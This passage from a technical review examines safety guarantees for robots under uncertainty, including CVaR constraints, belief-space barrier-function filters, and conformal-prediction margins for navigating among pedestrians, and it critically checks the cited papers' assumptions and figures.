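A chance constraint counts a scratch and a wreck as one failure each. A constraint on tail risk also takes severity into account. Let L be a loss, such as the depth in millimetres by which a robot arm intrudes on a required clearance, with negative values when there is room to spare. The value at risk at level β is the loss that the outcome stays at or below with probability β. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. Its general definition is

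CVaR_β(L) = min over η of [ η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / (1 − β) ].

Suppose the arm has 10 mm of clearance in 96% of cases and intrudes by 5 mm in the other 4%. It meets a chance constraint of 5%. At β = 0.95, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss of 5 mm and another 1% with a loss of −10 mm. Their average loss is (4 × 5 − 1 × 10)/5 = 2 mm, so the arm fails the constraint CVaR ≤ 0. If the intrusion were only 1 mm, the average would be −1.2 mm and the arm would meet the constraint, although its probability of failure would still be 4%.

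*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) applies this constraint to a robot that knows its own state but not some fixed property of its surroundings. For each planned stretch of motion, L is the negative of the smallest safety margin along it. CVaR is never below the value at risk, so CVaR_β(L) ≤ 0 implies that the whole stretch is safe with probability at least β. If the controller replans T times, Enwerem and colleagues guarantee that all the planned stretches are safe with probability at least 1 − T(1 − β). At β = 0.95, this bound reaches zero after 20 plans, which would take one second because the controller is designed to replan every 50 milliseconds.

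Enwerem and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a robot arm pushes a box into a slot that leaves 8.75 mm on each side. The camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm, more than the gap. The controller generates 64 random variations of its current plan, simulates each against 16 particles for the slot's position, and averages the plans, giving more weight to those that score well. A plan with a positive estimated CVaR loses 250 points per unit above zero. This turns the limit back into a fixed penalty, and they acknowledge that the sampled controller does not guarantee the constraint.

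Sixteen particles are also very few for estimating a tail. At β = 0.95, the estimated CVaR is the loss of the single worst particle. If a plan fails for 5% of possible slot positions, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 particles is at one of those positions.

| Setting | Successful insertions | Runs with outside contact |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.50 | 55% | 27% |
| β = 0.90 | 73% | 0% |
| β = 0.95 | 82% | 0% |
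| Baseline using the average slot position | 50% | 0% |

The stricter settings did better on both measures, so caution did not reduce success in these trials. But with 11 trials per setting, 82% and 55% correspond to nine and six successes, a difference that could easily be chance. The baseline's 50% is impossible with 11 trials, so it may have been run a different number of times. Even at β = 0.95, the smallest recorded margin was −23.4 mm, although the controller's CVaR estimate indicated that the constraint was met. Each control step took about 1.2 seconds to compute, 24 times as long as the robot would have had in reality.

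## Safety filters for robots that move continuously

The box-pushing controller was too slow to run on a real robot. A safety filter is much faster because it does not plan. Another controller proposes a motion, and the filter changes it only when the robot would otherwise come too close to danger. For robots that move continuously, these filters play the role of shields.

### Barrier functions for a known state

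Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at position 10 m and directly controls its speed u. The remaining distance, h = 10 − x, is positive as long as the robot is safe. A control barrier function limits how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Here dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 5 m/s when it is 5 m from the wall, but only at 1 m/s when it is 1 m away. The distance shrinks exponentially at worst, so it never reaches zero.

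Most robots have more complicated dynamics, often of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the drift (a current, for example) and g describes the effect of the control. The barrier condition is still linear in u, so the filter can find the nearest acceptable control by solving a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u_ref is the proposed control. If the other controller proposes 3 m/s, the filter leaves this unchanged at 5 m from the wall and reduces it to 2 m/s at 2 m.

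The method works only if, in every safe state, some available control satisfies the condition. A condition based on distance alone doesn't meet this requirement for a heavy robot that controls its acceleration, because a robot moving at 10 m/s cannot stop within a metre. Such robots need a second-order version of the condition that also accounts for speed.

### From states to beliefs

Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, extended the idea to Gaussian beliefs. For the wall, their barrier function would be

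h_b = 10 − μ − zσ,

where μ is the estimated position, σ is its standard deviation and z is the required distance in standard deviations, 2.33 for a risk limit of 1%. Between measurements, μ and σ follow known equations, and the same kind of quadratic program keeps h_b from becoming negative.

A measurement changes the belief abruptly. It reduces σ, which raises h_b, but it also shifts μ, which can lower h_b by more. In the paper's example, a drone is exactly at its 1% limit, with a variance of 0.3 in its position estimate and 0.1 in its sensor noise. Its next measurement has a 9% chance of pushing the belief over the limit. The filter can reduce this chance by keeping an extra margin before each measurement.

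In 100 simulated runs past a round obstacle, the filter had no collisions with the extra margin and one without it. Two earlier methods had three collisions each. These counts are too small to rank the methods by safety, but the filter was clearly faster, taking 1 to 2 milliseconds per decision compared with 350 for a controller that optimised a whole trajectory. A real drone using the filter made 20 flights through a corridor with changing sensor quality without a collision. The drone stopped in front of an obstacle and took about 5 to 10 seconds to get around it, because a filter does not plan a route past obstacles.

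*Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) extended the Gaussian version to sensors whose noise depends on the state. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) replaced the Gaussian belief with particles. The Gaussian and particle-based safety filters from 2023 limit the risk at each instant, but not over a whole mission.

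### Which particles must stay safe

The 2026 controller by Vahs and colleagues aims to provide a guarantee for the mission. Its safety filter covers the interval between two measurements as follows:

1. After a measurement, the robot has N particles. Each one then moves according to the robot's dynamics, with the same control but its own random disturbances.
2. The filter records each particle's smallest safety margin since the measurement. A particle that enters the unsafe area and leaves again therefore still counts as a failure.
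3. It ranks the particles by this margin and selects the best p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the permitted risk for the interval.
4. A quadratic program finds the control closest to the proposed one that satisfies a barrier condition for every selected particle.

The formula for p comes from conformal prediction. If the true state and the particles are independent draws from the same distribution, the true state's margin is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 margins. With 99 particles, it has a 1% chance of being the smallest, so if all 99 stay safe, the robot fails with a probability of at most 1%. With fewer than 99 particles, the method cannot certify a 1% limit. With 8,000, at least 7,921 must stay safe.

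### Driving the robot to reduce its uncertainty

A filter alone can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal, because the robot may have no safe way forward when its position is very uncertain. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a controller that gathers information. The controller uses a Lyapunov function, which is positive until the system reaches a target and which some control can always reduce on average. The target here is a belief concentrated enough for the robot to know whether it has reached the goal.

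They measure uncertainty by the radius of a ball around the estimated position that contains the true position with 99% probability. Entropy would not work, because when it is calculated directly from 2,000 equally weighted particles, it is always 7.6, however widely the particles are spread.

A suitable Lyapunov function W is hard to design by hand, so the method learns one by reinforcement learning in simulation. The agent pays a cost of at least 1 per step until the ball is small enough, and W is its lowest expected discounted cost. Bellman's equation then implies that the best action changes the expected value of W to at most

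(W − 1) / γ.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a value of 50 falls to 49.5 or less. The argument works as long as W is below 100. At each measurement, the controller changes a simple goal-seeking controller's proposal as little as possible while still reducing W. The safety filter then checks the result.

The proof requires the exact optimal cost, but the neural network only approximates it. Vahs and colleagues tested a small version that used two particles, starting it from 10,000 random beliefs. The two versions of the decrease condition held in 98% and 95% of cases, and every simulated robot reached its target belief. The learned function is a useful guide, but it does not strictly satisfy the definition.

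### Results in simulation and on a floating robot

The main tests used two problems, with 100 runs each. In "light-dark", a robot on a line starts anywhere between −10 and 10 and must stop near zero. Its sensor works best at the edge of the unsafe area, which begins at 10. In "antenna", a robot in a plane measures only its distance to an antenna, so its belief can have a complicated shape. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal, stayed safe and did both.

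| Controller | Light-dark: reached | Safe | Both | Antenna: reached | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tree search | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Goal-seeking only | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| With safety filter | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| With information gathering | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| All three parts | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

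The middle rows show why the robot needs both information gathering and the filter. Without information gathering, the filter kept the robot safe, but the robot usually failed to reach the antenna goal. The robot drove into the unsafe area to gather information when it had no filter.

The comparison with tree search is less informative. The tree-search planners maximise expected reward, tuning a multiplier to limit expected cost, and do not directly optimise for a high probability of success. Vahs and colleagues based the reward on the distance to the goal and the cost on the distance to the unsafe area, and kept the settings from an earlier paper. In both problems the robot first has to move away from the goal to find its position, which the reward discourages. The results show only that these planners do badly with this set-up, and tree search may still be able to solve the problems.

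The tests support running the parts at different speeds. With a planning step of 1 second instead of 0.1, the best tree search reached the light-dark goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. The longer step let it plan further ahead but made it slower to react.

In a third problem, "bumper", the robot knows the map but can find its position only by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues varied η, the amount by which W had to fall at each measurement. Lowering η from 1 to 0.4 let the robot postpone bumps until it reached walls along its route, which shortened the average successful path from 7.12 to 4.22 m. But the share of safe runs fell from 97% to 88%. At 0.1, many robots ran out of time before finding their position.

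The filter and the information-gathering controller can also block each other. In one bumper run, a bump left two groups of particles. The goal-seeking controller steered the robot towards the goal, but that would have taken one group through the unsafe area, so the filter held the robot still. W stopped falling, which revealed the problem. Switching to the action that reduced W fastest freed the robot, but this isn't guaranteed to work every time.

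The hardware test used a platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor to imitate weightlessness. A spacecraft robot has lost its cameras and must reach a repair station by detecting impacts with walls. It used 8,000 particles and a filter that ran 50 times a second. The learned function came directly from simulation. In one run, the robot bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped again before it could confirm that it had reached the station. In another scenario, two starting positions within the same initial belief led to different sequences of bumps. The method worked in real time on a physical robot, but there were too few runs to estimate a failure rate. The robot also relied on an external motion-capture system for its velocity, with artificial noise added.

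### From one interval to a whole mission

The two main simulated problems allowed a risk of 0.01 per measurement interval. At five measurements per second, a 10-second run has 50 intervals, so the paper's formula guarantees a safety probability of only 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, for the whole run. The complete controller stayed safe in 198 of 200 runs. In the bumper problem, Vahs and colleagues raised the permitted risk to 0.1 per interval because the robot "would not move otherwise". Over 50 intervals, that guarantees a safety probability of just 0.005, so the theorem accounts for almost none of the 88% and 97% above.

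To keep the risk of a mission with M intervals below d, the designer should set the risk per interval to

δ = 1 − (1 − d)^(1/M).

The paper instead prints 1 − d^(1/M), which uses the permitted risk d where the required safety probability, 1 − d, belongs. For a mission risk of 0.05 and 50 intervals, the printed formula gives 0.058 per interval, which would guarantee a safety probability of 5% instead of 95%. The correct value is about 0.001. At that value, the filter needs at least 975 particles, and with the minimum number, all of them must stay safe. Even with 8,000 particles, it may ignore only seven. An hour-long mission at the same measurement rate has 18,000 intervals and would need about 350,000 particles.

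Multiplying the probabilities is also too optimistic if the robot does not notice when it enters the unsafe area. The risks may then add up, as in the example of the slamming door, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 50 intervals is 0.5, not 0.605. For small risks the difference hardly matters, since dividing a total risk of 0.05 by 50 also gives 0.001 per interval.

### What the guarantee assumes

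The guarantee for a single interval assumes that the particles are independent draws from the true belief. Particle filters break this assumption when they resample, because they copy the particles that fit the latest measurement and delete others. If a bump leaves 8,000 particles at only 50 distinct positions, they provide little more evidence than 50 independent draws, which is too few to certify a 1% limit. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only as the number of particles approaches infinity.

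The filter uses the same particles to choose the control and to judge its safety, so its guarantee can fail even if the particles are independent. Suppose a robot can take any of 100 routes, each independently hazardous with probability 0.03, and it has 99 particles. A given route looks safe in all 99 with probability 0.049, so there is a 99% chance that at least one route does. If the robot takes that route, the risk is still 3%, which exceeds the 1% limit from the ranking argument. The theorem does not correct for this error, though more particles reduce it. With 8,000 particles, about 240 would show a hazard on each route, far more than the 79 that the filter may ignore.

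The proof also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. A single control has to suit every selected particle, which may be impossible for a robot that cannot stop. For example, a small aircraft may have an obstacle ahead on its left or on its right, depending on where it actually is, and no single turn avoids both. The published algorithm includes no fallback for such cases. Random disturbances could also push a robot with limited speed over the boundary, but in the light-dark problem they were so weak compared with the robot's speed that this risk was negligible.

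Vahs and colleagues extend the guarantee beyond one interval by assuming that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. They report no violations in their tests, but the assumption cannot hold in general. By Bayes' rule, the expected risk after a measurement equals the risk before it. If the risk is already at its limit and some readings would lower it, others must raise it above the limit. For example, if 1% of the particles are unsafe and a reading is ten times as likely from their positions as from the others, that reading raises the risk to 9.2%.

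### A margin for surprises

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, calculate how much a measurement may change before the belief breaks its limit. Their filter is for a robot that knows its own position but not how many moving objects surround it. Each particle is a possible object, and the total weight of the particles in a region is the expected number of objects there, Λ. If the objects follow a Poisson distribution, the region is empty with probability e^(−Λ). To keep the risk below τ, the filter therefore has to ensure that, for the region too close to the robot,

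Λ ≤ ln(1 / (1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.05, the limit is 0.051 expected objects. The filter aims for a stricter risk level, say 0.01, so a measurement can add 0.041 without exceeding the limit. An object that suddenly appears from behind another can easily add more than that. Han and colleagues also point out that the controller is not required to restore this margin before the next measurement, so the guarantee does not carry over from one measurement to the next. If no control meets the condition, their filter relaxes it at a high penalty, so the robot always has a command but temporarily loses the guarantee.

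The most informative experiment required a robot to keep four moving objects in view. With a risk level of 0.01, the robot succeeded in all 100 runs, and with 0.2 it failed in five. It failed in 49 runs when the filter reduced the particles to one average position per object, and in 31 when the filter used only the most likely position. All four versions used the same estimator, so the gain came from considering the whole belief.

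In three obstacle-avoidance tests, the collision rate was at most 1%, compared with 19% to 64% for a filter that treated every obstacle as stationary. Much of this improvement may therefore come from predicting motion. An underwater robot with sonar also kept its distance from obstacles in a tank while its operator steered towards them. In simulation, each decision took less than 5 milliseconds on average, even with 8,000 particles.

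### Planning the whole path

A motion planner can avoid dead ends by considering the whole path before the robot moves. The planner in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (Mazouz, Ho and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree of Gaussian beliefs by trying random controls, and keeps a branch only if it passes a check that uses a belief barrier function.

Future measurements are unknown during planning, so the planner adds two kinds of uncertainty, the error in the robot's estimate and the variation in the estimate itself. A measurement reduces the error and increases the variation by the same amount, so measuring alone leaves the total unchanged. The total falls only when the robot uses the better estimate to steer back towards its path.

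Earlier planners of this type checked for collisions only when the robot took a measurement, so a path could cut through an obstacle between measurements. Mazouz and colleagues also check many intermediate points. In simulations of four environments, their plans had a 0.94 to 1.00 probability of reaching the goal without a collision, compared with 0.05 to 0.65 for the earlier approach. Planning took 2 to 12 seconds.

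The risk limit was 0.1 at each instant, so it did not cap the risk of the whole trip. In the hardest environment, the plans met even this limit in only 91% to 92% of checks, although every plan should satisfy it according to a theorem. Gaps between the checked points may explain the shortfall. The method also needs linear dynamics and Gaussian beliefs, so it could not represent the two separate groups of particles that trapped the bumper robot.

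*PRISM* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) divides the problem into two parts. The robot first reduces the spread of its possible positions while staying near its starting point. It then follows a path planned for its average position, with the obstacles enlarged to allow for the remaining spread. The planner is certain to find a path in finite time if the start and goal are stationary, the initial spread is small enough, the goal tolerates the remaining spread and the passages are wide enough. In a cluttered simulated environment, it found paths for 97% to 100% of the hardest starting conditions, while the other planners each found paths for less than 45%.

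This guarantee covers random motion but not partial observability. The controller has to know the robot's true state because it corrects the difference between that state and the planned one, and the model contains no sensors. The "belief" in this planner describes where disturbances may take the robot, not what the robot knows about its position. To use the method with noisy sensors, a designer would have to account for estimation error in both the controller and the obstacle margins.

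## Avoiding people and vehicles whose movements must be predicted

A shield computed in advance relies on a fixed list of unsafe states, which is out of date after one step among moving pedestrians. Adding the positions of 45 pedestrians on a grid of 400 cells to the POMDP's state would multiply the number of states by about 10¹¹⁷. The model would also have to include every move a pedestrian could make, such as stopping, turning round or starting to run. The belief support would then soon allow for a pedestrian in any nearby cell, and the shield would block almost every action.

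*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that builds a new shield at every step instead. The planner predicts where people will walk and sets a margin around each predicted position based on how wrong recent predictions have been. The shield keeps the robot out of these margins with probability one, so the remaining risk is that a pedestrian strays outside the margin.

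### Margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction sets such a margin by applying the ranking argument from the particle-based safety filter to past prediction errors. Given k past errors, the margin is the ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest, where δ is the permitted probability of a miss. The argument fails if the distribution of errors changes over time, for example when the robot moves from a quiet corridor into a busy hall.

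Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, replaces the fixed δ in the rank formula with a parameter λ that responds to mistakes:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + α(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate. A miss lowers λ, so the next margin is set to a larger past error. An error within the margin raises λ slightly. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adapted the rule to predictions several steps ahead. The robot cannot yet check its prediction of where a pedestrian will be in three steps, so it checks the one it made three steps ago. It keeps a separate λ for each number of steps ahead.

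Sheng and colleagues work through an example with one pedestrian, with distances in grid cells. The pedestrian is at (16.702, 9.726), and the previous step's prediction was (16.650, 9.682), so the error is 0.068. The prediction counts as correct because the error is within the margin of 0.736. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.0008, λ rises from 0.0495 to 0.04954. The planner keeps the last 30 errors, and 31 × (1 − 0.04954) is 29.46, which rounds up to 30. The new margin is the 30th smallest error, which is the largest, so it stays at 0.736. The margin for two steps ahead is 1.329.

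With these settings the rule hardly adapts. The margin is the largest of the last 30 errors whenever λ lies between 1/31 and 2/31, or 0.032 and 0.065. Starting from 0.05, λ rises above this range only after 363 correct predictions in a row, and falls below it only after 24 misses in quick succession. Below the range, the formula selects the 31st smallest of 30 errors, which does not exist, so the margin becomes infinite. If the next error were equally likely to have any rank, the largest of 30 would cover it with probability 30/31, or 0.968, above the required 0.95.

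### Building the shield at every step

At each step, the planner goes through the following stages:

1. It predicts each pedestrian's position one, two and three steps ahead, using a neural network trained on recorded trajectories.
2. It updates the margins for the three prediction distances.
3. For each of the three steps, it marks a cell as unsafe if its distance from any predicted position is less than the required clearance plus the margin.
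4. It builds winning regions backwards. The region for step three contains every belief support that the robot could reach by then and that includes no unsafe cell. A support belongs to the region for step two if it includes no cell that is unsafe at step two and some action leads only to supports in the region for step three. The region for step one follows in the same way.
5. It runs POMCP and checks every simulated action, as with the shields for fixed hazards, but against the winning region for that step.

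In the example, the required clearance is two cells. The predicted positions are (17.334, 9.711) and (17.947, 9.743), so cells within 2.736 of the first are unsafe at step one, and cells within 3.329 of the second are unsafe at step two. A simulated robot at (17, 5) moves east to (18, 5), which is safe because it is 4.76 from the first position. It then moves north to (18, 7), which is unsafe because it is 2.74 from the second position, so the planner removes "north" at that point in the tree.

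A winning region here gives a weaker guarantee than one for fixed hazards. It ensures that the robot stays outside the margins for up to three steps but doesn't require a path to the goal, so progress depends entirely on the rewards. The shield checks only the first three steps of simulations that can run to 200.

### Tests with recorded pedestrians

Sheng and colleagues tested the planner on three sets of recorded pedestrian movements (ETH, Hotel and GC). The robot crosses a grid to a destination. Each move takes it two cells with probability 0.9 and one cell with probability 0.1, and it can locate itself only to within a block of four cells. Its reward is 1,000 for reaching the destination, minus 1 per step and 10 per collision. The target is to keep a clearance of at least half a cell 95% of the time. The table gives averages over 100 runs for the smallest and largest crowd in each set.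 "Prediction only" means a shield that treats the predictions as exact.

| Recording | Pedestrians | Safety rate: no shield | Prediction only | Full method | Travel time in seconds: no shield | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 45 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.974 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| ETH | 65 | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.967 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Hotel | 35 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| Hotel | 55 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.982 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
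| GC | 160 | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 39.3 | 71.4 |
| GC | 200 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.951 | 39.6 | 74.3 |

The full method met the target in every setting, while prediction alone, without the error margins, mostly missed it in ETH and GC. Building the shield takes little computing time. A planning step took 0.35 seconds on average, compared with 0.28 without a shield.

However, the safety rate is the share of time in a run without a violation, not the share of runs without one. In four of the nine settings tested, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged less than the required half cell. With 200 pedestrians in GC, it averaged 0.25 cells, so a typical run broke the requirement at some point.

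A slower trip can also lower the rate without reducing the time spent too close. In the same setting, the unshielded robot was too close for 10.5% of a 39.6-second trip, or about 4.2 seconds. The shielded robot was too close for 4.9% of a 74.3-second trip, or about 3.6 seconds. Most of the improvement in the rate therefore came from spending longer at a safe distance. In ETH with 45 pedestrians, the shield improved both measures, cutting the time spent too close from about 2.3 seconds to 0.6.

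### What the long-run average promises

The theorem behind the planner bounds an average. Over T steps, the average probability of keeping the clearance is at least

1 − δ − (λ₀ + α) / (Tα),

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ. With α = 0.0008 and λ₀ near 0.05, the last term is about 63.5/T. It falls to 0.01 only after some 6,350 steps. For a run of 100 steps, the theorem guarantees an average of just 0.315, and for 66 steps or fewer it guarantees nothing. The safety rates in the table are therefore evidence about the planner's behaviour in these crowds, and the theorem explains little of them.

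A higher learning rate would shorten the wait but make the margins erratic. With α = 0.05, the last term is 2/T, which falls to 0.01 after 200 steps. But a single miss would lower λ from 0.05 to 0.0025, well below 1/31, so the margin would become infinite and take 12 more steps to become finite again. Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite margin with the largest error physically possible in one step, which may still leave the robot nowhere to go.

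A short run can also be more cautious than its target requires. When Dixit and colleagues predicted the motion of a chaotic double pendulum, the margins failed to cover between 0.9% and 2.4% of one-step prediction errors, although the target allowed 10%.

Meeting the long-run average doesn't ensure that the margin holds in close encounters, because most steps may pass with nobody near the robot. If close encounters make up less than 5% of all steps, the margin could fail in every one of them and still meet the target. The proof also uses only the one-step margins. The margins for two and three steps ahead help the robot keep more actions available, but the theorem doesn't depend on their accuracy.

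The theorem also assumes that the robot sees every pedestrian's exact position. Partial observability therefore concerns only the robot's own position, and the calculation leaves out anyone hidden behind a pillar. Another assumption is that the particles represent the belief well enough, which is easy to satisfy here because the robot always knows its position to within four cells.

The proof also treats the positions of all pedestrians as one joint prediction, so a miss occurs when the combined error is too large. The paper's formula for computing time suggests that the planner instead calculates a separate margin for each pedestrian. If each of 200 pedestrians is outside their own margin 5% of the time, an average of ten are outside at each step. Few of them would be near the robot, but the proof does not cover separate margins.

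### A guarantee for the whole trip

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) limit the risk over a whole mission by calibrating the margins before the trip. They collect trajectories from the same kind of scene and divide the permitted risk δ equally among the T steps. The probability that any of the T one-step margins fails is then at most δ, even if the failures are dependent. A model predictive controller, which plans a path several steps ahead and replans after each step, keeps the vehicle outside the margins.

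This stronger guarantee needs more data and wider margins. With δ = 0.05 and 30 steps, each step may fail with probability at most 0.0017, and a finite margin requires at least 599 calibration trajectories.

In the driving simulator CARLA, a car using this method crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues take this result as confirmation of their theorem, although the test differed from the theorem's setup in three ways. Each run had 60 planning steps, but the margins divided the risk among 30, so the guarantee for a full run would be 90%, not 95%. For each number of steps predicted ahead, the controller used the smallest margin from any point in the run. It could also enter a margin, at a penalty, when it had no other plan.

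### When a new prediction removes every safe action

Sheng et al., Dixit et al. and Lindemann et al. all assume that their planners still have a safe action after each prediction update. Suppose people stand in a square grid, 2.5 cells apart, and the robot must keep a clearance of 0.5 cells. The centre of each square is 1.77 cells from the nearest people. With an error margin of 0.7 cells, the robot has to stay 1.2 cells away from everyone, so it can wait in the centre. If one person then moves unexpectedly, causing an error of 1.5 cells, the largest-of-30 rule raises the margin to 1.5. The robot now has to stay 2 cells away from everyone, which is impossible anywhere in the crowd, and the large error stays in the window for 30 steps.

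Sheng and colleagues' algorithm takes a winning belief as its input and has no rule for what the robot should do without one. In their grid, the robot has no action for standing still.

Dixit and colleagues measured how often a controller had a feasible plan in simulations of a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws at each risk level. The controller had a feasible plan in only 83.8% of simulations at δ = 0.025 and 80.9% at δ = 0.05. Among the simulations with a feasible plan, it avoided the frisbee in 99.2% and 100% of cases, respectively. A second controller, which assumed Gaussian errors, had a plan in over 97% of simulations but kept a greater distance on average. Dixit and colleagues attribute the first controller's lack of a feasible plan to sudden jumps in the margins when the learning rate is too high.

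The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a full solution an open problem and notes that planners can add slack variables in practice. These turn the limit back into a penalty on plans that enter a margin.

For missions of fixed length, Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024) prove in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* that an initial plan can never become infeasible. They calibrate the margins so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction made during the mission is within its margin. Old predictions therefore remain as reliable as new ones. For example, a robot might predict at the start that a pedestrian will be between 2 and 6 metres along a corridor at step 20, and two steps later predict between 5 and 9 metres for the same step. If both predictions are right, the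 pedestrian will be between 5 and 6 metres along. A robot that planned to stop at 7 metres can then keep its plan, although the latest prediction alone would rule it out.

Stamouli and colleagues show why this matters in a simulated run. Lindemann and colleagues' controller loses its plan at the second step because its updated margin covers the robot's goal, while Stamouli and colleagues' controller continues. The newer method's margins were also slightly tighter. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 973 stayed within them throughout, compared with 984 for the older method and a target of 900. The robot still needs a feasible plan at the start, and the proof assumes that the pedestrians ignore the robot.

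Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, accept that safe actions sometimes run out and include those moments in the guarantee. Their planner first computes a path that treats the margins as penalties, so it always has a candidate. It then checks the whole path against the margins. If the path fails, the planner checks a list of alternatives such as holding still, slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. The bound is

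share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + B + N,

where N is the share of steps without a certified action, B is the share of steps at which the tracker has missed a relevant pedestrian, and r_T is a correction that vanishes as T grows. If the robot has no certified action in 10% of steps, a 5% target gives a bound of at least 15%. The robot can count N during operation, but it can't count B, because it doesn't know whom it has missed.

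The correction shrinks more slowly than in the earlier theorem, roughly in proportion to 1/log T. If one of the constants in the update rule is 0.1, r_T is 0.017 after 10,000 steps and still 0.011 after a million. The margin also covers the combined error for the whole crowd. If the predictions for 25 people are each wrong by 0.1 metres, the combined error is 0.5 metres, and the planner needs a margin of that size around each person.

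### People who react to the robot

In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did. Real people may step aside, which helps the robot, or hesitate, which makes them harder to predict. Adaptive margins remain valid in principle, because their long-run bound holds for any sequence of errors, but margins calibrated in advance can become invalid. For example, if a car calibrates its margins on people crossing in front of a slow car and then uses them to drive faster, people will cross differently.

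Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this by changing the robot's behaviour gradually. The robot starts with a margin r so wide that it is safe for any behaviour. It repeats the resulting plan many times and calculates from these runs the margin q that would have been enough. It can't adopt q at once, because a smaller margin changes its path, and the new path may change how others move. Let κ be the most that the others' paths can shift per metre of change in the margin. The new margin r′ then has to satisfy

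r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|,

and when q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

In a simulation with a quadcopter flying among five others, r was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the first set of runs gave q = 1.31. The formula reduced the quadcopter's margin to (1.31 + 4.8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after five rounds the margin was 1.02 metres. The paper's guarantee at every round is that the quadcopter stays safe over the whole trajectory with probability at least 0.9. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the collected data.

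In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor is deliberately designed to ignore this reaction. Without the correction, a margin of about 0.54 metres, calibrated only once, contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90%. The corrected margin settled near 0.78 metres and met the target. A path outside the margin need not mean a collision, especially when the pedestrian is moving away. In the quadcopter test, there were no collisions under any rule, because the other aircraft had learned to avoid one another.

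This method is difficult to use on a street because κ relies on the assumption that a small change in the car's motion can cause only a small change in the pedestrian's. A person at the kerb who is deciding whether to cross may go or wait depending on a slight difference in the car's speed, and that choice soon changes the person's position by metres. The method also needs many repetitions of the same plan in the same scene, 1,000 per round for the car and 200 for the quadcopter. The theorem that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3, so it does not apply to the quadcopter test, although the margin did settle there.

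*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between recalibrating and replanning, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes the interaction in the prediction itself. A learned model samples what nearby people might do next given how they and the robot have moved so far. A barrier function then keeps the robot away from them, and how strictly it does so depends on the uncertainty in those samples. The tests used recorded crowd data, with 100 trials in each of five scenarios.

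Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that adaptive methods warm up too slowly for a robot that has to cross a crowd now. Their robot simulates the crowd's response to its current plan many times, calculates new margins from the prediction errors in those simulations, and replans with them. It repeats this until the plan and margins stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it stops at the limit, the final plan may differ from the one it simulated, so the margins may not fit.

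The margins also depend on how the simulator models human behaviour. Huang and colleagues use ORCA, an algorithm in which every simulated person continually adjusts their velocity to avoid collisions, including with the robot. A person looking at a phone does not do that, and because the simulated crowd includes no such people, the robot cannot learn from it to leave them a wider margin.

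## Sensor models that are learned or uncertain

The guarantees so far hold only if the model's probabilities are correct. At the fork, the sensor is right 90% of the time, but somebody has to measure that figure, and it can mislead the robot in three ways.

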